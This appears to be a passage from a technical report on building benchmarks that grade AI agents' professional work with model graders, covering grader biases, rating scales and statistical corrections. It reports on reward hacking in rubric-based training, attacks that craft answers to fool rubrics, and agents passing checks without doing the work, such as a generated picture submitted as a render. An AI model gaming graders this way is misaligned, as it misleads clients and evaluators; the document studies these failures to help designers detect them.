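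The average errors on the essays are more informative than the exact-match rates, because exact matching counts a mark one point off the same as one four points off. Averaged over the four graders, the error was 0.83 points for unchanged essays, 0.85 for longer versions and 0.83 for shorter ones, so length made no visible difference. One of the three layout tests, apparently the one with blank lines, raised the error to 1.3 points. Gemini's error rose from 0.4 to 1.3.

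The most worrying result is in the last row of the table. When a rewrite reversed the meaning of a FORTRESS reply, the graders judged the new version correctly only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

Dev and colleagues also edited records of agents at work, producing 16 with a planted violation and 16 that satisfied the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, detected 11 of the 16 violations, while the other three graders each detected 14. Gemini accepted only 12 of the 16 satisfactory records, while the others each accepted 15. Each gap is only three records, but Opus would make agents look better than they are, and Gemini would make them look worse. A combination of three graders was right in 90.6% of cases, the same as the best single graders.

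A person had to edit 14 of the 16 records with planted violations before they were usable, so generating tests for long records still takes a lot of manual work. The four graders are also old by now. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of them, did as well as or better than the others on most of the material, at about a twentieth of Claude's cost per point of accuracy. A model's price is therefore a poor guide to how reliably it grades.

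Designers can reduce a preference for length by writing criteria that name the required content, since a criterion such as "The report is thorough" encourages the grader to judge by length. If layout isn't part of the job, they can convert all the texts to one plain format before grading. For a slide deck or a floor plan, where appearance is part of what the client pays for, human experts can instead grade a sample, and the designer can check whether the model's marks exceed theirs by more when the work is longer or better looking.

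### The grader's own model family

GDPval provides some evidence that graders judge work from their own model family differently. Its automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers.

Experts also agree less with each other about strong models. But the grader came closer to the experts' level of agreement on other companies' models than on OpenAI's, so the difficulty of judging strong models doesn't seem to fully explain the result.

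However, the agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader scored OpenAI's models too high or too low. Testing for favouritism requires subtracting the experts' average score for each model from the grader's average score and checking whether the difference is larger for OpenAI's models than for the others.

A model grader doesn't always favor models from its own family. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B graded biology answers by an older Gemma model and by Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions came from a multiple-choice test, so the right answers were known. The older Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen, but Gemma 4's grades placed it 11.5 points behind.

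Without human verdicts, a benchmark designer can have models from two companies each grade both companies' agents and compare the scores. Suppose company X's model gives X's agent 60% and Y's agent 50%, while company Y's model gives them 52% and 54%. X's agent leads by ten points with the first grader but trails by two with the second. At least one grader must treat the two agents unequally, though the scores don't show which one. Even a third company's grader must be checked against human verdicts on each agent's work.

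### The rating scale

When a grader gives marks instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the range of the scale can also change the results. Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models mark the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed.

They measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which reaches 1 only if two sets of marks are identical. Ordinary correlation would also be 1 if the models always gave one point less than the students. The table compares the models' average marks with the students' for all the items and for four of the benchmarks:

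| Material | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended chat answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li, Zhao and colleagues recommend a scale from 0 to 5, which gave the best overall agreement. But its lead over 0 to 100 was small, and 0 to 10 did best on MT-Bench, the material closest to open-ended work. The texts were also short, and the students were not professionals judging their own field. The study supports trying a scale from 0 to 5 first, though any improvement is likely to be small.

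The evidence against changing the scale partway through is stronger. On MT-Bench, the same model's marks on the three scales had an average intraclass correlation of only 0.740, even after conversion to the same range. For judging whether a text was toxic, the figure was 0.949. So a 7 out of 10 for a report isn't interchangeable with a 70 out of 100 from the same grader. Before comparing results from different scales, a designer should regrade a sample on both. Where the work allows it, splitting the mark into yes-or-no criteria avoids the problem.

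### Strict and lenient graders

Two graders can put essays in nearly the same order and still give very different marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, models whose marks correlated equally well with human marks differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A grader whose marks correlate highly with those of experts may therefore still be far too lenient.

The wording of the prompt can cause such a shift. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), from KAUST Academy in Saudi Arabia, tested graders on a computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken and two people had marked. The best set-up was off by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two people differed by 2.61. But when a short introduction told the models to be strict graders, the error rose to eight points or more for 14 of the 17 open-weight models, and three of them stopped grading.

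Two sentences in the prompt about withholding credit caused the harm. One of them, "never give partial credit", was enough to make two of three models stop grading. The leading closed models from three companies also changed their marks, but by much less. After five small models were trained further on about 3,900 graded answers, the harsh prompts had almost no effect on them. Few benchmarks of professional work have that many graded deliverables, so their designers will usually have to test the exact prompt and then keep it unchanged.

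A new version of the grader can also shift the scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* found shifts of up to 13% of the scale between versions of the same model family, and one version became unavailable during the study. Regularly regrading a fixed set of graded work can reveal these shifts, and a set of 20 essays revealed four of the five. Recalibrating with 30 to 100 human-scored essays could remove most of the error that recalibration can remove.

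The simplest way to recalibrate a model grader is to subtract from its scores the average difference between its scores and the experts'. This works if the grader is equally lenient towards every agent.

### A grader tuned on older agents

The model grader that the Center for AI Safety built for the Remote Labor Index was more lenient toward some agents than others. The grader was itself an agent, and it opened the AI's deliverable and the freelancer's in real applications before deciding whether the AI's work was acceptable.

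The center tuned a single acceptance threshold on the combined work of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had accepted 3.3% of that work. With this threshold, the grader accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, while people accepted 8.33%. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results, with acceptance rates about three times the human rate for GPT-5.5 and two and a half times the human rate for Opus 4.8.

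One might think that the grader had always made the same kinds of mistakes and that better agents merely made them more visible. A short calculation rules this out. It needs three quantities:

- *p*, the share of deliverables that people accept
- *s*, the grader's *sensitivity*, which is the share of acceptable deliverables that it accepts
- *f*, its *false-positive rate*, which is the share of unacceptable deliverables that it accepts.

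The share that the grader accepts is then

*o* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

For the older agents, *p* was 3.3%, and the tuning made *o* about the same. Many pairs of error rates fit these two numbers. The table shows what three such pairs predict for the newer models:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate that gives 3.3% on the older agents | Prediction for GPT-5.5 | Prediction for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
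| 100% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 0% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| *What the grader accepted* | | *17.9%* | *18.8%* |

Any fixed pair of error rates that fits the older agents gives at most about 6% for GPT-5.5. The standard error of a 6% rate over 240 projects is about 1.5 points, which is too small for chance to explain the gap, so the error rates must have changed.

The counts also show that the change was in the grader's false-positive rate. If the grader judged all 240 projects, it accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 15. Even if those 43 included all 15, the grader wrongly accepted 28 of the other 225, a false-positive rate of at least 12.4%. On the older agents, the rate can't have been much above 3.4%, so it more than tripled.

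The Center for AI Safety attributes the grader's errors to its limited ability to use professional software, a weakness the agents share. This explains why the grader makes mistakes, but not by itself why it makes more of them when grading newer models. The newer models' failures probably look more convincing. Without opening a 3D program, the grader can easily reject an older agent's corrupt file or amateurish drawing, but it can't easily find a hidden fault in a polished deliverable.

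The tuning could not reveal this weakness because it used only the total. A grader can accept 3.3% of the work and be wrong about every project it accepts, as in the last of the three pairs above. The center would have learned more by comparing verdicts project by project, but the older agents produced so few acceptable deliverables that even this would have given only a rough estimate of the grader's sensitivity.

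### Working back from the grader's acceptance rate

If the designer knows the grader's error rates for the agent in question, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for model graders. The error rates come from a sample that both people and the grader have judged. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, *s* is the share of human-accepted deliverables that the grader accepts, and *f* is the share of human-rejected deliverables that it accepts.

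*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, applied this correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether the two review comments in each of 65,704 pairs made a similar point. In 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and wrongly called 3 of the other 94 similar (3.2%). If it called 10% of a large set similar, the corrected share would be (10% − 3.2%)/(87.1% − 3.2%), or 8.1%. The correction assumes, as the study points out, that the error rates are the same in all 65,704 pairs.

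When that assumption fails, the correction can make a score less accurate. Suppose the Remote Labor Index grader had a sensitivity of 80% on the older agents. Its false-positive rate must then have been about 0.7% for it to accept 3.3% of their work. Applying these rates to GPT-5.5's score of 17.9% gives (17.9% − 0.7%)/(80% − 0.7%), or about 22%. People accepted only 6.25% of GPT-5.5's work, so the uncorrected score was already almost three times too high, and the correction increases the error.

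### Adding the difference between people and the grader

A second correction doesn't need separate error rates. Human experts judge a random sample of the agent's work, and the designer adds the difference between their acceptance rate and the grader's to the grader's overall rate:

corrected rate = grader's overall rate + (experts' rate on the sample − grader's rate on the sample).

The same formula works for marks and rubric scores, because it only requires an average. The estimator that works back from the acceptance rate is limited to yes-or-no verdicts.

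An invented case shows both corrections. An agent does 240 tasks, and the grader accepts 43 of the results, or 17.9%. The agent also does 60 other tasks, drawn at random from the same collection, and both the grader and human experts judge these:

| 60 checked tasks | Experts accept | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 4 | 7 |
| Grader rejects | 0 | 49 |

The grader accepts 11 of the 60 and the experts accept 4, a difference of −7/60, or −11.7 points. Applying this to the grader's rate of 17.9% gives a corrected rate of 17.9% − 11.7% = 6.2%. The grader's error rates give the same figure. It accepts all 4 that the experts accept, a sensitivity of 100%, and 7 of the 56 that they reject, a false-positive rate of 12.5%, so the corrected rate is (17.9% − 12.5%)/(100% − 12.5%) = 6.2%.

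The corrected figure is much less precise than it looks. Its standard error combines the uncertainty of the difference on 60 tasks with that of the grader's rate on 240. The difference between the experts' verdict (1 or 0) and the grader's has a variance of 0.103, and the grader's verdicts have a variance of 0.147. The standard error is therefore

√(0.103/60 + 0.147/240) = 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points. A rough 95% interval runs from 0% to 16%.

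The designer could also have ignored the grader and used only the experts' verdicts:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 240 tasks | 17.9% | 2.5 points, plus the bias |
| Experts alone, 60 tasks | 6.7% | 3.2 points |
| Grader plus the difference | 6.2% | 4.8 points |
| Working back from the error rates | 6.2% | 5.5 points or more |
| Grader plus the difference, with a weight | 6.5% | 2.8 points |

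The experts' verdicts alone are more precise than either simple correction, because the grader is wrong so often here that its 240 verdicts add more noise than information. If the 60 tasks were among the 240, the standard error of the plain difference would fall to about 3.9 points, still higher than the 3.2 points for the experts' verdicts alone.

The last row uses a refinement called PPI++, which starts from the experts' rate and gives the grader only as much influence as it deserves:

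experts' rate on the sample + λ × (grader's overall rate − grader's rate on the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain difference, and λ = 0 gives the experts' rate alone. The best value here is about 0.29, which lowers the standard error from 3.2 to 2.8 points, a small improvement for grading 240 tasks.

A better grader would save more work. If it had wrongly accepted one of the 60 deliverables instead of seven, and about 8% of the 240, the plain difference would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Experts alone would need to check about 100 tasks to get that precision.

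### When the corrections fail

Correcting a score using the grader's error rates fails when the grader barely distinguishes good work from bad. The denominator, *s* − *f*, is then close to zero, so small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the corrected score. If the grader's overall acceptance rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate, the corrected score is negative.

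The correction is also unreliable when few deliverables are acceptable. In the invented case, the sensitivity of 100% is estimated from only four acceptable deliverables, and a grader with a true sensitivity of 50% would recognise all four one time in 16. At that sensitivity, the corrected rate would be 14% instead of 6.2%. The standard error of 5.5 points omits this uncertainty because a sensitivity estimate of 100% adds no variance to it.

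Adding the difference avoids the division, but the checked sample must be random and come from the same agent and the same mix of tasks. Suppose experts check only work that the grader accepted, to catch its mistakes. If they confirm 4 of 11 deliverables, the difference is −64 points and the corrected score is an impossible −46%. Such a sample can still be used, but it needs different arithmetic.

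For example, experts could check all 43 deliverables the grader accepted and a random sample of 60 of the 197 it rejected. If they confirm 15 of the 43 and find nothing acceptable among the 60, the agent completed at least 15 of 240 tasks, or 6.25%. At 95% confidence, up to about 5% of the rejected work could still be acceptable, which would add about four percentage points. This takes 103 checks, but the only remaining uncertainty about the accepted work comes from the experts' own mistakes.

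A grader may also be reliable on dashboards but unreliable on 3D models. If dashboards make up a larger share of the labelled sample than of the benchmark, both corrections will be inaccurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a statistical method that allows error rates to differ between parts of the material. But estimating them separately requires enough human verdicts for each part, and 60 tasks spread over several kinds of work would leave only a handful for each kind.

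### Comparing two agents

The formula for the acceptance rate also shows why a biased grader can still rank agents correctly. If its error rates are the same for agents A and B, subtracting one acceptance rate from the other gives

*o*ₐ − *o*ᵦ = (*s* − *f*) × (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ).

The false positives cancel, and the better agent stays ahead as long as *s* is larger than *f*. But its measured lead shrinks. With a sensitivity (*s*) of 70% and a false-positive rate (*f*) of 20%, a true lead of ten points becomes five. This helps explain why the Remote Labor Index grader ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Its error rates differed between the older and newer agents, but in a way that favoured the better ones.

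When the error rates change in the other direction, the ranking can reverse. In Fiedler's biology test, the grader Mistral Large had an *s* − *f* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for those of the older Gemma model. The table shows its estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | +4.8 | |
| Grader alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
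| Working back, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Working back, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models more than doubled the grader's mistake and still produced an interval that looked conclusive. Using separate rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right winner but overstated its lead by ten points.

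The result was less extreme on mathematics questions, where Gemma was better by only 0.3 points and the grader's error rates for the two models did not differ detectably. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When two agents are nearly tied, even a small difference in the grader's error rates for them can decide the ranking.

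For a close comparison, experts therefore need to check work by both agents, preferably on the same tasks. Using one set of human verdicts for both agents halves the labelling, but the designer first needs verdicts on both agents' work to show that the grader treats them alike. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's error rates for each model, with their intervals and the size of the labelled sample. If *s* − *f* is small or differs between models, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

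## Results that meet the criteria without doing the job

In one Remote Labor Index (RLI) task, the client wanted photorealistic renders of a flat. GPT-5.5 submitted a bathroom picture that looked like one, but it came from an image generator. The Center for AI Safety shows that the 3D model in the same package was malformed.

A render is a picture that software calculates from a 3D model. If the model has the right dimensions, the render shows how the finished room will look, including whether the toilet fits in the spot the client marked. An image generator can draw a beautiful bathroom that wouldn't fit in the flat. Such a picture might satisfy a client who only wants ideas for tiles, but a contractor can't build from it.

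A grader who opens only the picture may have no reason to reject it. To notice the problem, the grader has to open the 3D project in a program such as Blender, look at the geometry and move the virtual camera to the picture's viewpoint. If the project shows a different view from there, the picture isn't a render of it. Someone who knows the program can check this quickly, but the Center for AI Safety expects an AI grader that can't reliably operate the software to skip this check.

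The wording of a rubric can make a grader more likely to pass work that doesn't do the job. For example, three generated pictures meet the criterion "Every bathroom design has three views" even if they don't match the submitted 3D model. A better criterion is "Rendering the submitted 3D model from the same viewpoint gives the submitted picture", because those pictures would fail it and the grader would know to open the model file.

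### How bad work passes

The picture is a case of surface compliance, a term that covers clumsy work as well as deliberate tricks, because the score is wrong either way. Such work can pass for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

| Cause | What could happen with the flat | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric omits something important | No criterion asks whether the pictures match the 3D model | Compare rubric scores with experts' verdicts on the whole work |
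| The grader accepts a claim as evidence | The agent writes that every door can open, and the grader measures nothing | Make the grader name the file and the place that prove it |
| The check credits an empty or wrong answer | "No door is blocked" is true of a blank page | Test the benchmark with an agent that does nothing |
| The model trained on similar rubrics | The model adds a legend and a list of assumptions to every plan because earlier graders rewarded them | Use a different grader, and read the work that scores highest |

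### What the check leaves out

The best measurements of how much a check can miss come from software, because maintainers of public projects regularly decide whether to accept other people's code. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, has twice compared automated tests with a full review of the code.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its attempts and judged none ready to use.

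Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests, so the zero is less striking than it sounds. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, whereas the tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger comparison, this time with real maintainers. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a pull request came from a model or a person, although they may sometimes have guessed.

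Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own earlier decisions. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its work accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rates were still on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' test pass rates. Without it, the difference was 35 points. Maintainers objected to some changes because of style or the project's conventions. In other cases, the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem, although it had passed every test.

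The adjustment is based on a small sample of 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted rate for the model with 34% could be between 42% and 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

The choice of check greatly affects what a score seems to mean. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when tests judged success and eight minutes when maintainers did. METR had to extrapolate both figures because most of the tasks are similar in length, but it considers the large difference between them a solid result.

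These results don't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be larger or smaller today.

### Rubrics that require an answer when there is none

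A model that writes a rubric may not consider whether the client has asked for something impossible. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. One task is to give a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents report no trials of whether it prevents infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients.

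Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trial existed. But a lack of trials doesn't mean a drug has no effect. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained why no figure was possible scored 36.

Qin and colleagues tested eleven models' rubrics in the same way:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents.
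2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer that should score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one prepared in advance.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against a list of claims that the documents do and don't allow.

The attack succeeds if its answer makes a forbidden claim and scores at least as high as the honest one. On 150 tasks, it succeeded against 8% of the rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, with the other nine models in between. On 45 harder tasks, even the best model's rubrics failed 36% of the time. Qin and colleagues had chosen these tasks because attacks on them had already succeeded against at least two of three models, so high failure rates are unsurprising.

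When the rubrics followed the list of allowed and forbidden claims, no attack succeeded on the 45 tasks. A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped less. It reduced successful attacks from 16 to 10 for Claude Opus 5, a change that could be due to chance, and from 30 to 22 for Claude Sonnet 5. A designer therefore needs to work out what an honest answer to each task looks like.

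The measured rates also depend heavily on the model that checks for forbidden claims. Qin and colleagues changed only this model, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores. The success rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two models confirmed all 15 violations that Opus found, so the models differed mainly in how many more they found. Designers can't use these figures to estimate how often a generated rubric will fail in practice, especially since the attacker could read the rubric, which agents in a benchmark usually can't.

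The collection also includes 48 tasks that have an answer, most of which closely resemble the impossible ones. Without such tasks, a rubric could do well by rewarding every refusal. A benchmark of professional work could use similar pairs, such as one valuation task with the balance sheet missing and another with it in an unexpected folder.

### Claims that pass for evidence

Even a complete rubric fails if the grader is satisfied too easily. In a study of how models learn to exploit graders, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a grader marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. The answers were about medicine and science. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and the descriptions fell into three groups:

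- In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- In 35%, the grader gave credit for something that the answer never stated, such as a conclusion that it only seemed to imply.
- In 29%, the answer dealt with the right topic or a related concept but didn't make the required claim.

The cases came from two graders, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A designer who uses a stronger grader should therefore expect fewer mistakes but look for the same kinds.

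Splitting compound criteria should prevent many mistakes of the first kind. For the others, a designer can require the grader to quote the sentence or name the spreadsheet cell that satisfies the criterion, which makes the grader more likely to detect when that sentence or cell is missing.

When a quoted sentence may be false, the grader needs evidence beyond the quotation, and the criterion should specify what counts. For example, if an agent notes that "all doors open freely", the grader can verify this only from the drawing. The criterion could specify the distance between the door and the nearest piece of furniture in the drawing file.

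### Checks that credit an empty answer

Some checks give credit when the agent has produced nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a set of guidelines for testing agents, and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. In seven of the ten, a passing result didn't reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten had faulty tasks, such as ones an agent could solve by a shortcut or couldn't solve at all.

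Their best-known example is τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some customers ask for things that company policy forbids, such as a refund on a nonrefundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that sends empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, and such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. BenchJack, a 2026 audit of agent benchmarks, also looked for ways to score without doing the work.

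Rubrics that award points for the absence of a fault give credit to an empty file. The scoring formula that Mahmoud and colleagues give for training does this, but it does no harm there, because only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt count, and all the criteria in their own data were for wanted features anyway. If copied into a benchmark, the formula would give every agent points before it did any work, and more points on tasks whose rubrics list more faults.

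### How a model learns a grader's weaknesses

Rubrics are now also used to train models through *rubric-based reinforcement learning*. A model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores each with a rubric, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the higher-scoring ones. After thousands of prompts, the model has learned to do whatever raises the grader's score, which doesn't always make the answers better.

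Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide the score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise in a grader's scores raises some and lowers others at random, so a model can't learn to exploit it. But if the grader is consistently biased toward a feature, such as a confident tone, the model can learn to produce that feature. *Reward hacking* occurs when the part of the score due to bias grows while the true quality of the answers stagnates or falls.

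In ordinary training, nobody can measure the parts separately, so Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced a bias. One grader scored each answer with the rubric, and a second added half a point if the answer had a certain feature. The feature was a particular word, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular layout. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each of the eight combinations of these four features with two sets of prompts, one on following instructions and one on health.

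The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight. The table shows when this began. It also shows an odds ratio from early in training, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones:

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Training step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
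| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Particular layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each set, the model started to exploit a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it, plausibly because training reinforced the feature along with the good work. This is a problem for graders, because features that often accompany good work, such as a tidy summary, are also the least suspicious.

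The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. The experiment shows that one known bias can cause reward hacking, but not how often ordinary graders have a bias this strong, because Wang and colleagues chose its size.

### A training grader and a stronger one

Researchers study reward hacking with ordinary graders by comparing the grader used in training with a stronger one that doesn't influence training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. The stronger grader was a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

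Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to mark as met. They then calculated the share of these that all three panel members rejected:

| Training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
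| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. The 83% agreement rate, which might look acceptable for a benchmark, was measured on answers from a model that hadn't yet adapted to the grader.

*Rubric Dropout* describes a similar comparison, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger one. Yang and colleagues tested the model every 20 steps on questions outside the training data. When they trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, the scores from both graders rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training grader's score rose to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

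A fixed bias can't explain this. If the training grader always scored answers 30 points too high, its curve would have the same shape as the other, just 30 points higher. The stronger grader could have become too strict as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also read the answers. Late in training, these were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a science question had reached the length limit.

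Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is missing, so it is harder to learn. The table shows the stronger grader's scores for the 8B model, with and without this change:

| | Highest score | Average late in training (steps 400–600) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
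| Medicine, about half the criteria left out | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria left out | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The method slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science, training with the full rubric and stopping at the peak would have produced a better model than leaving out half the criteria and continuing to step 600. But finding the peak requires the stronger grader, which costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered the task.

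### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

Using a stronger grader can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues showed this by having the same three panel models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel chose the trained version on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but chose the untrained version on 78.4% without it.

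The judges without a rubric also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by about one point.

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. A model could therefore gain points by writing more, even if some of it was wrong, and its answers did become longer and contain more false claims.

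No human experts took part in this comparison, so we don't know whether doctors would also have preferred the shorter answers. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a correlation between longer answers and lower quality doesn't prove that the rubric's balance caused the decline. It would still be useful for designers to calculate how much of a rubric's weight an agent could earn just by including more material.

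### From training to benchmarks

The rates from the training studies can't be used to estimate how many benchmark passes are false, because a benchmark doesn't train the agents it tests. An agent that attempts each of 240 projects once, without seeing the rubrics or its scores, can't learn the grader's weaknesses during the test. The studies also used small models, short written answers and, in the worst cases, a weak grader from 2024.

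If a developer trained a model with rubrics similar to the benchmark's, the model may already add whatever such rubrics reward. The effect is likely to be stronger if the same model graded its answers in training and now grades the benchmark. Developers seldom publish which graders they used, so a benchmark designer can't be sure of choosing a different one, but grading a sample of answers with models from several companies may reveal the problem.

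People can also optimise for a grader without training the model. A company that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score chooses partly for quality and partly for the grader's mistakes. The same happens when a model grader picks the best of several deliverables, or when an agent revises its work until a critic passes it. If the critic and the benchmark's grader are the same model, the agent can correct the flaws the grader would detect but gets no feedback on any others.

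The most useful idea to borrow is comparing how scores from a cheap grader and from experts change between model versions. If the grader's scores rise while the experts' scores on a sample stay flat, the newer version has probably become better at getting high scores from the grader rather than at the task. The gap between the two sets of scores can widen even if the model wasn't trained against that grader, as the RLI grader's overestimate of newer models suggests.

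### Testing the benchmark before using it

A benchmark designer can find many of these faults before any real agent takes the test.

The easiest test is to grade an agent that does nothing. For every task, the designer submits an empty folder, then blank files with the correct names, then the client's own input files unchanged. A fourth submission adds only a message claiming that the work is finished. All four should score zero. If only the fourth earns points, the grader is treating the claim as evidence of the work. If the agent is right to leave the files unchanged, as when a refund is forbidden, the task should also require it to give the customer the correct reason.

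The next step is to make deliverables that look polished but are wrong. The designer takes work that experts have accepted and plants one serious fault in each copy, for example:

- a generated picture in place of a render
- typed numbers in place of a spreadsheet's formulas
- six furniture layouts that differ only in the angle of the sofa
- a price in the wrong currency in an otherwise correct valuation.

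The grader should also judge the unchanged originals, since a grader that rejects everything would catch every fault. Twenty faulty copies are enough to reveal a large weakness but not to rule out a small one. A grader that catches all 20 could still miss up to 14% of such faults, at 95% confidence.

Planted faults only cover problems that the designer has thought of. To find others, experts can judge a sample of real deliverables as a whole, before they see the rubric or its scores. Suppose they do this for 50 deliverables:

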